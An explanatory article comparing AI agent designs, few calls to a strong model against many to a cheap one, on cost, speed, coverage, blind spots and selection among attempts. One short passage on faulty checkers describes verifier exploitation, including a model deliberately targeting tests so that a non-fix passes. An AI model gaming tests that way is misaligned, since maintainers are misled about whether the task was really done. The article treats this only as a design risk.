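# Many Cheap Model Calls or a Few Expensive Ones: How AI Agent Designs Compare

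## What is being compared, and on what terms

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Developers build AI agents by connecting such a model to ordinary software that sends it requests, runs the commands it writes and returns the results to it. With a limited budget, they must choose between sending a few requests to an expensive, capable model and sending many to a cheap, less capable one. At late-2026 prices, one request to a top model costs about as much as eighty requests of the same length to a small model from the same company.

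A *call* is one request to a model and the one response it returns. Of two models given the same task, the "strong" one succeeds more often in a single attempt, and the other is "weak". These labels go out of date quickly. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, from October 2025, Anthropic reported that its new small model coded about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed.

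### One bug, four designs

Suppose a calendar library shows events on the wrong day if they fall in the hour when the clocks go back. Its repository contains several hundred files and a suite of automated tests, which run the code on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. The maintainer wants a patch that fixes this bug and breaks nothing else.

The maintainer could make one call to a strong model. A short program collects the bug report and the files that probably matter, sends them to the model and applies the patch it returns. This program is the *scaffold*, which determines what to ask, what to run, what to keep and when to stop. Here the scaffold does very little, so the quality of the fix depends almost entirely on the model.

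The maintainer could instead send the same request to a weak model twenty times. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the twenty patches differ. The scaffold applies each one to a fresh copy of the repository, runs the tests, and returns a patch that passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses the word "resampling" for generating candidates until one satisfies a *verifier*. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a trained scoring model, or another language model acting as judge.

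Suppose three of the twenty patches are correct. The task then counts towards *coverage*, the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. The maintainer still needs a single patch, and picking it without access to the correct answer is *selection*. Suppose also that five patches pass the tests, the three correct ones and two *false positives*, which fail on a date no test includes. A random pick among the five will be wrong two times in five.

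An *oracle verifier* never accepts a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers in mathematics as the standard example, and they describe unit tests and language-model judges as imperfect verifiers. They also distinguish verification, which judges each attempt separately, from ranking, which compares the attempts and keeps the best. Majority voting, where the scaffold returns the most common answer, needs no verifier, but it suits short answers such as numbers much better than patches, since two correct patches rarely match line for line.

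A weak model can also work in an *agent loop*. The model requests a file, and the scaffold returns its contents. The model then edits a line, and the scaffold runs the tests and returns the error message. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit, which might take a hundred calls. Because each call builds on the last, the model can find and fix its mistakes, but it can also use sixty calls building on a wrong guess it made in the third.

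The remaining design splits the job into small steps that the scaffold sets in advance: find the faulty function, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check every other place that uses the function. At each step the scaffold calls the weak model several times and keeps the majority answer or one that a checker accepts. The model has much less freedom than in the agent loop, where it chooses its next move. Someone has to know beforehand how to divide the task, which is easier for a clock bug than for "make this library faster".

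These designs are easier to analyse separately, but working systems often combine them. For example, a system might run several agent loops in parallel and choose among their patches, or use both cheap and strong models.

### Ability, speed and price

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes every agent by its quality, cost and latency, the time a user waits. A developer can change each of these to some extent without changing the others, though people often lump them together by describing small models as "fast and weak" or "cheap and fast".

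Price is the simplest to look up. Developers charge by the *token*, a small unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. OpenAI charges separately for the tokens a model takes in (input), those it has stored from an earlier request (cached input, at a steep discount) and those it generates (output). The prices below come from Anthropic's product pages *Claude Fable 5.2*, for its most capable generally available technical model, and *Claude Haiku 5.5*, for its smallest current model. The speed labels come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, which still lists Fable 5.1, the preceding version of the large model.

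| | Claude Fable 5.2 (strong) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (cheap) |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $8 | $0.10 |
| Output, per million tokens | $40 | $0.50 |
| Prompts over 100,000 tokens | same price | $0.50 input, $2.50 output |
| Anthropic's speed label | "Slower" (Fable 5.1) | "Fastest" |
| Optional fast mode | up to 2.5 times the speed, at $16 and $80 | none on offer |

The price gap is eightyfold for short prompts and sixteenfold for long ones. This difference matters for agent loops because their prompts grow as the work goes on. OpenAI's prices are the same at both ends. GPT-6.2 Astra is listed at $8 and $40 in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and GPT-6 Luna, which the company sells for high-volume work, is $0.10 and $0.50.

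Large and small models differ far less in speed than in price. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI guarantees enterprise customers more than 80 tokens per second from the large GPT-5.6 Sol and more than 100 from the small GPT-5.6 Luna, both from its previous generation, at list prices of $60 and $2.40 per million output tokens. In *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku*, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 65 tokens per second for the strong model, Fable, and 109 for the small one, Haiku, when Fable cost ten times as much.

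Customers can also pay for speed separately, by changing a setting on the request while keeping the same model. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra at the standard rate, $20 in its cheapest tier, $80 in fast mode and, until the end of February 2027, $120 in "Ultrafast" mode. Customers who can wait get 30% off for a two-hour window and 40% off for an eight-hour one. OpenAI reported in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) that it served GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, fourteen times its standard speed, and said that real-time speed had until then typically meant choosing a smaller or more specialised model. Customers no longer have to make that choice if they can pay for Ultrafast mode and OpenAI gives them access.

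Ability is harder to specify because it depends on how long a model works as well as which model it is. Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much text they produce in reaching an answer. Haiku 5.5 is the first of Anthropic's small models to have one, so a weak model can now reason at length too. *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) plots OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models at their various effort levels. For every setting of the mid-priced model, Terra, some setting of the cheaper or more expensive model scored higher for no more money, or as high for less. A comparison should therefore state the weak model's effort level as well as its name.

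Effort also affects the cost of a task, so models with the same token prices can differ in cost per task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the two tied on the firm's general index, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task.

### How much work one call holds

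A reasoning model writes out a long working before its answer, so one call does more than it did a few years ago, when it was roughly a single quick guess. The working is serial because each token depends on the tokens before it. Within one response, the model can propose a fix for the clock bug, trace it through an example, find that it fails and try another. Anthropic provides no way to turn this working off on Fable models.

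A single call can include a lot of such work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* sets a limit of 128,000 output tokens per response, and Anthropic's current models have the same limit. At 65 tokens per second, a response of that length would take about 33 minutes, and it would cost $5.12 at Fable 5.2's output price or just over six cents at Haiku 5.5's. Few calls come near the limit, but output length still varies widely in ordinary use. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5.1 through its whole set of tests at five effort levels, the total output grew elevenfold from the lowest level to the highest, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million.

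One strong call and a long loop of weak calls differ only in degree, because both are forms of *serial spending*, which puts the budget into one long run. Twenty independent attempts are *parallel spending*, which divides the budget among separate shorter runs. An agent loop also gets feedback from outside the model between calls. It runs the tests and sees how the code actually fails, whereas a model that traces an example in its own reasoning may trace it wrongly.

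Even that distinction is becoming less clear. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes hosted tools, and "subagents" that work on parts of a job in parallel, as standard features of the company's interface. A developer who sends what looks like one request may be paying for dozens of calls. A count of calls is meaningful only if it includes those made by subagents.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

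A comparison at a *matched budget* gives each design the same amount of some resource. That resource could reasonably be money, computation, number of calls or elapsed time, and the choice greatly affects how much work the weak model can do.

If an attempt to fix the clock bug reads 60,000 tokens of code and writes 10,000, it costs 88 cents with Fable 5.2, 48 for the reading and 40 for the writing. With Haiku 5.5 it costs 1.1 cents. Twenty weak attempts cost 22 cents, a quarter of the price of one strong attempt, so comparing one against twenty at these prices already favours the strong side. Every patch also needs a machine to run the tests on, and OpenAI charges 3 cents for twenty minutes in its smallest hosted container. If each attempt uses one such session, a weak attempt costs 4.1 cents and a strong one 91.

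| Held equal to one strong attempt | What the weak model gets |
|---|---|
| Number of calls | 1 attempt |
| Money, tokens only | 80 attempts |
| Money, tokens and test machine | about 22 attempts |
| Elapsed time, one after another | fewer than 2 attempts |
| Elapsed time, side by side | as many as the provider's rate limits allow |

The time rows use the speeds that Artificial Analysis measured on the earlier pair of models, 65 and 109 tokens per second. They leave out the time for reading the code and running the tests.

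If each model gets one call, the strong model wins by definition. If each gets the same budget, the weak model gets dozens of tries, and the result depends on whether anything can pick out the good ones. If each gets the same amount of time, parallel attempts look excellent and agent loops look poor. Eighty sequential calls, each generating 1,000 tokens, take about twelve minutes at 109 tokens per second, compared with two and a half minutes for the strong model's call. A team repairing a live outage and a team clearing a backlog overnight could sensibly choose different designs from the same data.

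Researchers tend to prefer computation as the measure, because it reflects what the hardware does and does not depend on a company's margins and promotions. The arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active for that token. A model with 7 billion active parameters can therefore generate about ten tokens with the computation that a model with 70 billion uses for one. Outsiders can calculate this when developers publish a model's design, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose the sizes of the models above, so outsiders have to compare those by price.

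Conclusions that depend on prices can change when prices do. Fable 5.1 cost ten times as much per token as Haiku 4.5, while Fable 5.2 costs eighty times as much as Haiku 5.5. A finding that "ten weak calls fall short of one strong call for the same money" could be sound for the earlier pair but uninformative about the later one. One remedy is to report cost and accuracy together and let readers choose their own budget. *Claude Haiku 4.5 High (October 2025)*, a page of Princeton University's HAL leaderboard for agents, does this. It also marks the cases where the model is on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no rival on the leaderboard is cheaper and at least as accurate, or more accurate and no more expensive.

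Another remedy is to deliberately favor the weak model in the comparison. Stroebl and colleagues ask how a weak model with unlimited attempts would compare with a strong model given only one. If the weak model still does worse, its price doesn't matter.

Agent designs should be scored on the finished task, whatever the budget. DAPLab points out that in an agent with several steps, each step's output shapes the next step's input, and a wrong final answer does not show which step caused it. A model that looks best at each step in isolation may not be part of the best combination.

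### Errors, faulty checkers and oversight

Two designs with the same success rate and cost may still fail in quite different ways, and three questions reveal the differences.

The designs differ in how errors accumulate. In an agent loop, a wrong guess about which function is at fault can cause errors in every later call. Twenty separate attempts each start afresh, but they come from one model, and if that model handles clocks going back incorrectly, it may do so in all twenty. These are *correlated errors*, which occur on the same items more often than they would if the attempts were statistically independent, and they limit how much repetition can help.

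A faulty verifier can accept a patch that doesn't fix the bug. If the test checks only one date, for example, a patch that simply returns the expected answer for that date will pass. This is *verifier exploitation*, which means satisfying the verifier without doing the task. It can happen by chance or because a model deliberately targets the tests. It can also happen because a scaffold tries hundreds of patches and keeps whatever passes, which is in effect a search for holes in the tests. A single unchecked call to a strong model avoids this problem because there is no verifier to exploit, but it also lacks the protection a verifier provides.

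*Oversight* is the ability of people, or of tools they trust, to see what a system is doing, judge it and halt it. A single call that only returns a patch gives the maintainer one patch to read before anything changes. An agent loop leaves a log of a hundred actions, some of which took effect before anyone looked. In the step-by-step design, the scaffold can pause after every step for a person to inspect the work, but this helps only if someone has time to look and the fault is visible in a single step.

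## Repeated sampling: the chance that one attempt succeeds

The simplest many-call design sends a weak model the same request several times and keeps any attempt that works. How well it does depends on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, each one fails with probability 1 − p, and all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

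coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the weak model fixes the clock bug 15% of the time, five attempts give a 56% chance of at least one correct patch, ten give 80% and twenty give 96%. Each attempt removes 15% of the remaining chance of failure, so the early ones add the most. Reaching a 95% chance takes roughly 3/p attempts, which is about 20 here and about 300 if p is 1%. This chance, called coverage, is an upper limit on the design's success rate, because selection can still fail to pick a correct patch.

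### From one task to many

A benchmark score is an average of p over many tasks, and the formula does not work on averages. A model that scores 65% might have a 65% chance of solving each task, in which case at least one of two attempts succeeds on 87.75% of them. Or it might always solve 65% of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case retries do not help.

For two attempts, the difference has an exact size. If m is the average success chance, then

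coverage after two attempts = 1 − (1 − m)² − Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of the success chance between tasks. It is zero for the model that has the same chance everywhere. For the all-or-nothing model it is 0.65 × 0.35, or 22.75 points, which is the whole gain from the second attempt. With more attempts the error runs in the same direction. As long as attempts at each task are independent, putting a benchmark score into the formula gives the most optimistic answer possible.

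### Where to spend a fixed budget

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, a study of programming contests, give a rule for choosing between solvers on one task. A solver can be a model, an agent or any other design, provided that each attempt has a fixed cost c and a fixed chance p of success. If attempts are independent and success is obvious when it comes, the whole budget should go to the solver with the highest value of

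−ln(1 − p) / c

The proof starts from the chance that every attempt fails, which is the product of 1 − p over all attempts. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each attempt with a given solver adds a fixed amount, −ln(1 − p), and the goal is to make the total as large as the budget allows. Dividing that amount by the price of an attempt gives each solver's rate per dollar. If R is the highest rate and C is the budget, no mixture of solvers can bring the total above R × C, and spending the whole budget on the solver with the highest rate reaches it. The argument allows fractions of an attempt, so its conclusion can be wrong when the budget covers only two or three attempts.

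Dong and Shigida contrast their measure with "cost of pass", c/p, the average cost of one success. The two measures rank solvers almost identically when p is small but can rank them differently when it is large. Suppose solver A succeeds half the time for $1 and solver B succeeds 99% of the time for $2.50. A has the lower cost per success, $2.00 against $2.53. But on a $5 budget, five attempts with A all fail 3% of the time, while two attempts with B both fail 0.01% of the time.

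The rule applies to a single task. Dong and Shigida acknowledge that a mixture can be better over a set of tasks. If A solves only the geometry problems and B only the algebra problems, a developer who can run two attempts per problem will solve more by running A and B once each.

### Two cheap attempts or one expensive one

In December 2026, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model that anyone can download, and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a private coding test drawn from its own work. Ergo passed 65.4% of the tasks and Opus 85.3%. An Ergo attempt cost $1.41 and took 14.3 minutes on average. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon's cloud division said Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus and was about 3.5 times as fast, which implies roughly $14 and 50 minutes for an Opus attempt.

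If one Opus attempt costs 1 and one Ergo attempt costs 0.1, and their scores are rounded to 85% and 65%, Ergo's rate is −ln(0.35)/0.1, or about 10.5, and Opus's is −ln(0.15)/1, or about 1.9. Under full independence, two Ergo attempts cover 87.75% of the tasks, slightly more than one Opus attempt, at a fifth of the cost. Ten Ergo attempts, which cost the same as one Opus attempt, would cover 99.997%, but that figure is not credible.

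Ergo keeps the better rate as long as an attempt costs less than about 55% of an Opus attempt, so the price is not the weak point of this calculation. The price ratio varies from job to job. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Adam Bien ran each model once on an agent that summarises podcasts, and paid $0.21 to $0.35 for Ergo and $1.04 for Opus. Even at a third of the Opus price, Ergo's rate would be 3.1, against 1.9 for Opus.

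The weak assumption is that attempts are independent. Suppose Ergo never solves some of the tasks and has the same chance of solving each of the others, with its average success rate across all tasks still at 65%.

| Share of tasks Ergo never solves | Coverage, 2 attempts (a fifth of the cost of one Opus attempt) | Coverage, 10 attempts (same cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 83.1% | 90.0% |
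| 15% | 80.3% | 85.0% |
| 20% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| 35% | 65.0% | 65.0% |

Two Ergo attempts match one Opus attempt only if the hopeless share is 6% or less. Above 15%, no number of Ergo attempts is enough. Amazon's pass rates are for single attempts, so they are compatible with every row of the table. Running Ergo twice on each task would considerably narrow the range of possible hopeless shares, since about 12% of the tasks would fail both times if attempts were fully independent, and 35% would if failures always repeated.

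### Coverage in practice

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The models it tested are now several generations old, but the curves show how far results on real tasks differ from the single-task formula.

They generated a large pool of attempts for each problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated the chance that k attempts picked at random from the pool would include at least one correct attempt. With three correct patches in a pool of twenty, this gives 60% for k = 5. Putting the estimate p = 3/20 into that formula instead gives 56%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

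Coverage after k attempts often followed a curve of the form exp(a·k^b), with a and b both negative. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the fitted values on the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems were −1.33 and −0.43. These values give coverage of 26% after one attempt and 69% after twenty. A model with a 26% chance on every problem would have reached 99.8% after twenty. The fitted curve rises more slowly because real problem sets mix easy and hard problems, and the model solves the easy ones in the first few attempts but takes up to thousands to solve the hard ones. Llama's measured coverage was 82.9% after 100 attempts and 98.44% after 10,000.

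Their best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues (bug reports and requests) where a patch counts as correct if it passes the repository's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap model with downloadable weights, solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. Each attempt was a complete agent run with many model calls, so the result concerns repeated agent runs as much as repeated calls.

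Brown and colleagues also compared prices, using the same scaffold for all three models:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

The cheap model solved more issues than either rival at under a third of the cost, but its lead was much smaller than the formula would suggest. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every issue, five attempts would have solved 58% of the issues, almost twice the actual share. The saving depended on DeepSeek being about twenty times cheaper per attempt and on having a test suite to identify the good patches.

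At equal computation, the model with higher coverage depended on the task. Llama-3-8B had higher coverage than Llama-3-70B at every budget on two sets of mathematics problems and one of formal proofs. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the 70B model almost always had higher coverage. The fitted curves suggest that this is because the 8B model needs about four attempts to match one attempt by the 70B model on MATH, but about fifty on CodeContests. An attempt with the 70B model takes roughly nine times the computation, so the 8B model can make about nine attempts in its place, which is more than enough on MATH but far too few on CodeContests.

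### Blind spots

On some tasks a weak model has practically no chance, even with many attempts. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on CodeContests. None solved any problem in 10,000 attempts, probably because their training data contained too little code. Gemma-2B, which is smaller than several of them, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000.

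Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove a lemma about such blind spots. In its form for whole tasks, it splits the average chance of failure after k attempts into two parts:

failure after k attempts = B + R_k

B is the share of tasks on which the model's chance of success is exactly zero. R_k comes from tasks that the model could solve but missed in all k attempts, and it shrinks to zero as k grows. Coverage therefore approaches 1 − B, not 100%. A perfect verifier does not raise this limit, because the attempts on the remaining tasks include no correct answer.

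Their experiments include a case that resembles Ergo's. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, in a single attempt. With eight attempts per task, at least one succeeded on 79.0% of the tasks, and sixteen attempts raised that only to 79.2%. If every task had the same chance of being solved and failures were independent, eight attempts would have been enough for more than 99.9%. If Ergo levelled off in the same way on Amazon's test, ten attempts would still solve fewer tasks than one attempt by Opus. This is only an analogy, since both the model and the tasks are different.

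A plateau also does not measure B directly, as Sunkaraneni and colleagues warn. A task with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt will probably have no successes after sixteen attempts, or even after five hundred. If all k attempts fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/k. Strictly speaking, a model that gives every possible text some probability has no blind spots, and Brown and colleagues note that it would reach full coverage with unlimited samples, but a developer with a limited budget can treat a one-in-a-million chance as zero.

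A weaker model can be less reliable on the same tasks or unable to do some of them, and retries help only with unreliability. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) distinguishes the two by comparing Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On the BigCodeBench programming benchmark, the 7B model trailed the 32B model by 8.7 points with one attempt but by only 1.4 points in coverage after 50. On LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems, it still trailed by 5.7 points after 50 attempts. Even after 500 attempts, 57% of the LiveCodeBench tasks had no correct solution.

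Compression mostly does the milder kind of damage, lowering single-attempt accuracy but barely changing coverage. When Galanti and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter model with its weights stored at one bit each instead of sixteen, its single-attempt accuracy fell by 2.2 to 8.3 points on four benchmarks. Its coverage after fifty attempts changed by at most 1.5 points, and two to four attempts, filtered by tests, recovered the original single-attempt accuracy.

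### The cost of reading memory

Comparisons at equal computation usually count arithmetic operations. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kinetics* that this makes small models look better than they should, because modern chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch data. To produce each token, a model has to read from memory both its parameters and its *key-value cache*, a stored record of all the text so far. A busy provider reads the parameters once for thousands of simultaneous requests, so the amount of parameter reading per request is small. But each attempt needs its own cache for the text it writes, and the total amount of cache reading grows with the square of the attempt's length.

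Small models have large caches for their size. At 32,000 tokens, the cache of Qwen3-0.6B takes up 3.5 gigabytes, about three times as much as the model itself. The cache of Qwen3-32B, which has over fifty times the parameters, takes up only 8 gigabytes. Counting arithmetic alone, generating 8,000 tokens with a 14B model takes as much work as generating 24,000 with a 4B model. When most of the work is reading the cache, it takes as much as generating only about 9,000.

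Sadhukhan and colleagues recalculated coverage per unit of cost on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With memory left out of the cost, as in the old method, the cheapest way to reach high coverage was to sample a small model many times. With memory included, the cheapest way was to sample a 14B model fewer times. A larger budget was better spent on a bigger model until the model reached 14B, and on more attempts after that. In another model family, the threshold was 7B. The costs were calculated with a formula based on the specifications of an Nvidia B200 chip, not measured.

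The same paper finds that models with 0.6B to 4B parameters become competitive again over a wider range of budgets when they use *sparse attention*. A model with sparse attention reads only the most relevant parts of its cache, so the amount of reading no longer grows with the square of the length. Sadhukhan and colleagues also restrict their conclusion to large cloud services. On a personal machine with one user, loading the parameters can be the main demand on the hardware, and a smaller model may be the better choice.

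Galanti and colleagues studied that single-user situation. A chip serving one request spends most of its time waiting for parameters to arrive. If it works on eight attempts together, it can use each parameter eight times per load, so the extra attempts are cheap until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In a simplified model that ignores the cache, an Nvidia H100 reaches that point at about 295 simultaneous attempts. Real hardware gives out sooner. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, eight attempts by the 7B model took 1.73 times as long as one. They still compared well with a single attempt by the 32B model when both ran on a B200:

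| Benchmark | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt | Speed advantage of 7B | Energy advantage of 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0× | 1.9× |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9× | 6.7× |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3× | 1.3× |

The accuracies are for one program per task, which the scaffold selected using visible tests and the researchers scored on separate tests. The times and energies were measured, so they include the time and energy used by the cache. But the Qwen2.5-Coder models write their programs without long reasoning first, so their caches stay small, and the result does not carry over to models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens. The advantage also disappears when the weak model needs many attempts. On two Apple laptop chips, a 3B model needed sixteen attempts to match a 14B model on LiveCodeBench,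 and used more time and energy than the 14B model.

Customers who pay by the token aren't billed for memory traffic directly, but it may affect the price they pay. Haiku 5.5 has a surcharge on long prompts and Fable 5.2 does not. That difference would make sense if caches account for a larger share of the cost of running small models, though Anthropic may have other reasons for the surcharge.

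## Choosing the right answer from many attempts

High coverage helps the maintainer only if the scaffold can also recognise a correct attempt.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how much is lost in choosing among attempts. OLMo-2-0425-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, answered 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 32 times each. Hou then used several methods to choose one answer per question from the same set of answers.

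| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 20.9% |
| Majority vote over 32 | 45.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% of its verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Verifier with 30% reversed | 28.7% |
| Verifier with 50% reversed | 21.1% |
| Verifier that checks only the format | 21.3% |

The perfect verifier finds a right answer whenever at least one of the 32 attempts is right. A verifier that is right 90% of the time misses 43% of the possible gain, because wrong answers usually outnumber right ones. If 3 of the 32 answers are right, this verifier accepts on average 2.7 right answers and 2.9 wrong ones, so a random pick among them is right about half the time. The format check hardly helps, because about 94% of the model's responses pass it whether or not their number is correct.

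### What each selector needs

Majority voting requires answers that a program can match, and the right answer must be the model's most common one. If a model gives the right number 30% of the time and no wrong number more than 20% of the time, a large enough vote will pick the right number. If one wrong number comes up 35% of the time instead, adding more votes makes that number more likely to win. Accuracy stops improving once there are enough votes to identify the model's most common answer to each question.

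Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared voting with two kinds of model judge on GSM-Plus, a modified version of GSM8K. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the answers and one with 1.7 billion judged them.

| | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct | 49.1% | 63.6% | 75.0% | 83.6% |
| Judge compares pairs | 49.1% | 60.2% | 69.7% | 75.5% |
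| Judge scores each answer | – | 57.0% | 61.2% | 62.8% |
| Majority vote | 49.1% | 49.6% | 59.7% | 66.9% |
| Questions with a tie for the judge's top score | – | 56% | 80% | 93% |

A judge that scores each answer separately needs no labelled examples, but it has to assess each answer without comparing it to the others. Here, adding more attempts helped it less and less, because it often gave several answers the same top score. With eight attempts, it had ties for the top score on 93% of the questions, and majority voting had overtaken it.

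Pairwise comparison avoids most of these ties because the judge picks the better of two answers. It recovered 77% to 80% of the available gain at every pool size. But the number of pairs grows from one for two attempts to 28 for eight and 190 for twenty, and judging used 98% of all the tokens in this experiment. Judges can also favour the answer they read first, so Sunkaraneni and colleagues showed each pair in both orders in their software experiments and counted a win only if the two verdicts agreed.

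A judge can compare parts of answers instead of whole ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, merged the reasoning of several small models into a tree and asked a specially trained judge to decide only at the points where the reasoning diverged. When the models had first debated one another, this method averaged 59.9% over four benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for majority voting and 55.9% for an ordinary judge. Only the judge that focused on the points of divergence beat majority voting.

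A trained scorer is a model fitted to attempts that people or programs have already marked right or wrong. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) built a very simple one to choose between the answers of two language models. Its inputs are only numbers, such as the lengths of the answers, the probabilities the models gave their own words, and whether the answers agree. The labels are essential. A rule that used no labels and kept the answer whose words had the higher average log-probability did 3.7 points worse than always using the stronger model. A scorer stops improving once its inputs hold no further information about correctness, and it needs new labels when the models change.

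Tests work only on tasks whose results a program can check, but on those tasks they can make judges unnecessary. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiments on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, first attempts succeeded 59.5% of the time. Choosing among five attempts raised this to 99.0%, whether a committee of judges or a simple plan-checking program made the choice. Using the committee took 113.7 million tokens. Using the program took 18.1 million, all for writing the plans. Once every remaining attempt passes the tests, they can't separate the correct attempts from any wrong ones that also passed. On LiveCodeBench, choosing with the example tests published with each problem raised success from 70.2% to 75.2%, although 81.0% of the problems had a correct program among the five attempts.

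### What repetition can amplify

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that a selector cannot, in general, learn to recognise correct attempts just from seeing more attempts. In their counterexample, exactly one of M possible answers is wrong, and the model produces all M equally often whichever one is wrong. To be useful, a comparator given two of these answers, i and j, must choose j more than half the time if i is wrong, and i more than half the time if j is wrong. But the samples look the same in both cases, so the comparator behaves the same way in both and cannot meet both requirements.

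The proof describes a worst case. On GSM8K, the frequency of an answer did help identify the correct one, since majority voting more than doubled the score. But the proof shows that frequency isn't guaranteed to help, however many samples the developer buys.

A comparator that is slightly better than chance is much more useful, because taking the majority of repeated verdicts can make it more accurate. Suppose it picks the correct one of two attempts 60% of the time. If its verdicts are independent, the majority of 15 is right 79% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

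The design they analyse makes k attempts and has a critic examine each one m times, discarding any attempt that receives even one rejection. A comparator then votes r times on every surviving pair, and the scaffold returns the attempt that wins the most pairings. The chance that this fails to return a correct attempt is bounded by

chance of failure ≤ F + k² × (1 − β)^m × e^(−2rσ²)

- F is the chance that none of the k attempts is correct, blind spots included.
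- β is the chance that one critic call rejects a wrong attempt, so a wrong attempt survives all m calls with a chance of at most (1 − β)^m.
- σ is the comparator's edge over a coin toss, which is 0.1 for the judge that is right 60% of the time. A correct attempt fails to beat a wrong one in r votes with a chance of at most e^(−2rσ²).
- k² is an upper limit on the number of pairings between a correct and a wrong attempt, any of which could go wrong.

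The bound is "local" because it covers one decision, whether that is choosing a finished patch or a single step in a longer job. It assumes conditional independence, which means that once the attempts are fixed, repeated critic calls on the same attempt err independently of one another, and so do repeated votes on the same pair. The votes must also be independent of the critics' verdicts.

The bound also assumes that critics never reject a correct attempt. If each critic call rejects one with probability γ, the bound grows by m × γ, and adding critics eventually does more harm than good.

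The number of votes needed depends heavily on σ. With eight attempts and no critics, bringing the selection part of the bound below 5% takes 23 votes per pair at σ = 0.40, the average edge that Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured on hard mathematics problems. At σ = 0.04, the edge of a Qwen judge comparing software patches, it takes more than 2,200.

### Selection on real software tasks

Their main experiment tested selection among the GPT-5.4 nano patches for SWE-bench Verified, where one run solved 67.0% of the tasks and at least one of eight runs solved 79.0%. Critics and comparators, also run on nano, chose one patch per task without seeing the hidden tests that decide the score, and 76.4% of the chosen patches were correct. The improvement over one run was 78% of what perfect selection would have achieved, or about 75% when measured from the average run in the pool of eight, which solved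 68.4%.

*Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni et al., May 2026 version) compares this result with the scores of stronger models run once. The developers of these models have since replaced them all.

| Design | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one run | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one run | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, eight runs, perfect selection | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4, one run | 78.2% |
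| GPT-5.4 nano, eight runs, actual selection | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one run | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, one run | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, one run | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, one run | 67.0% |

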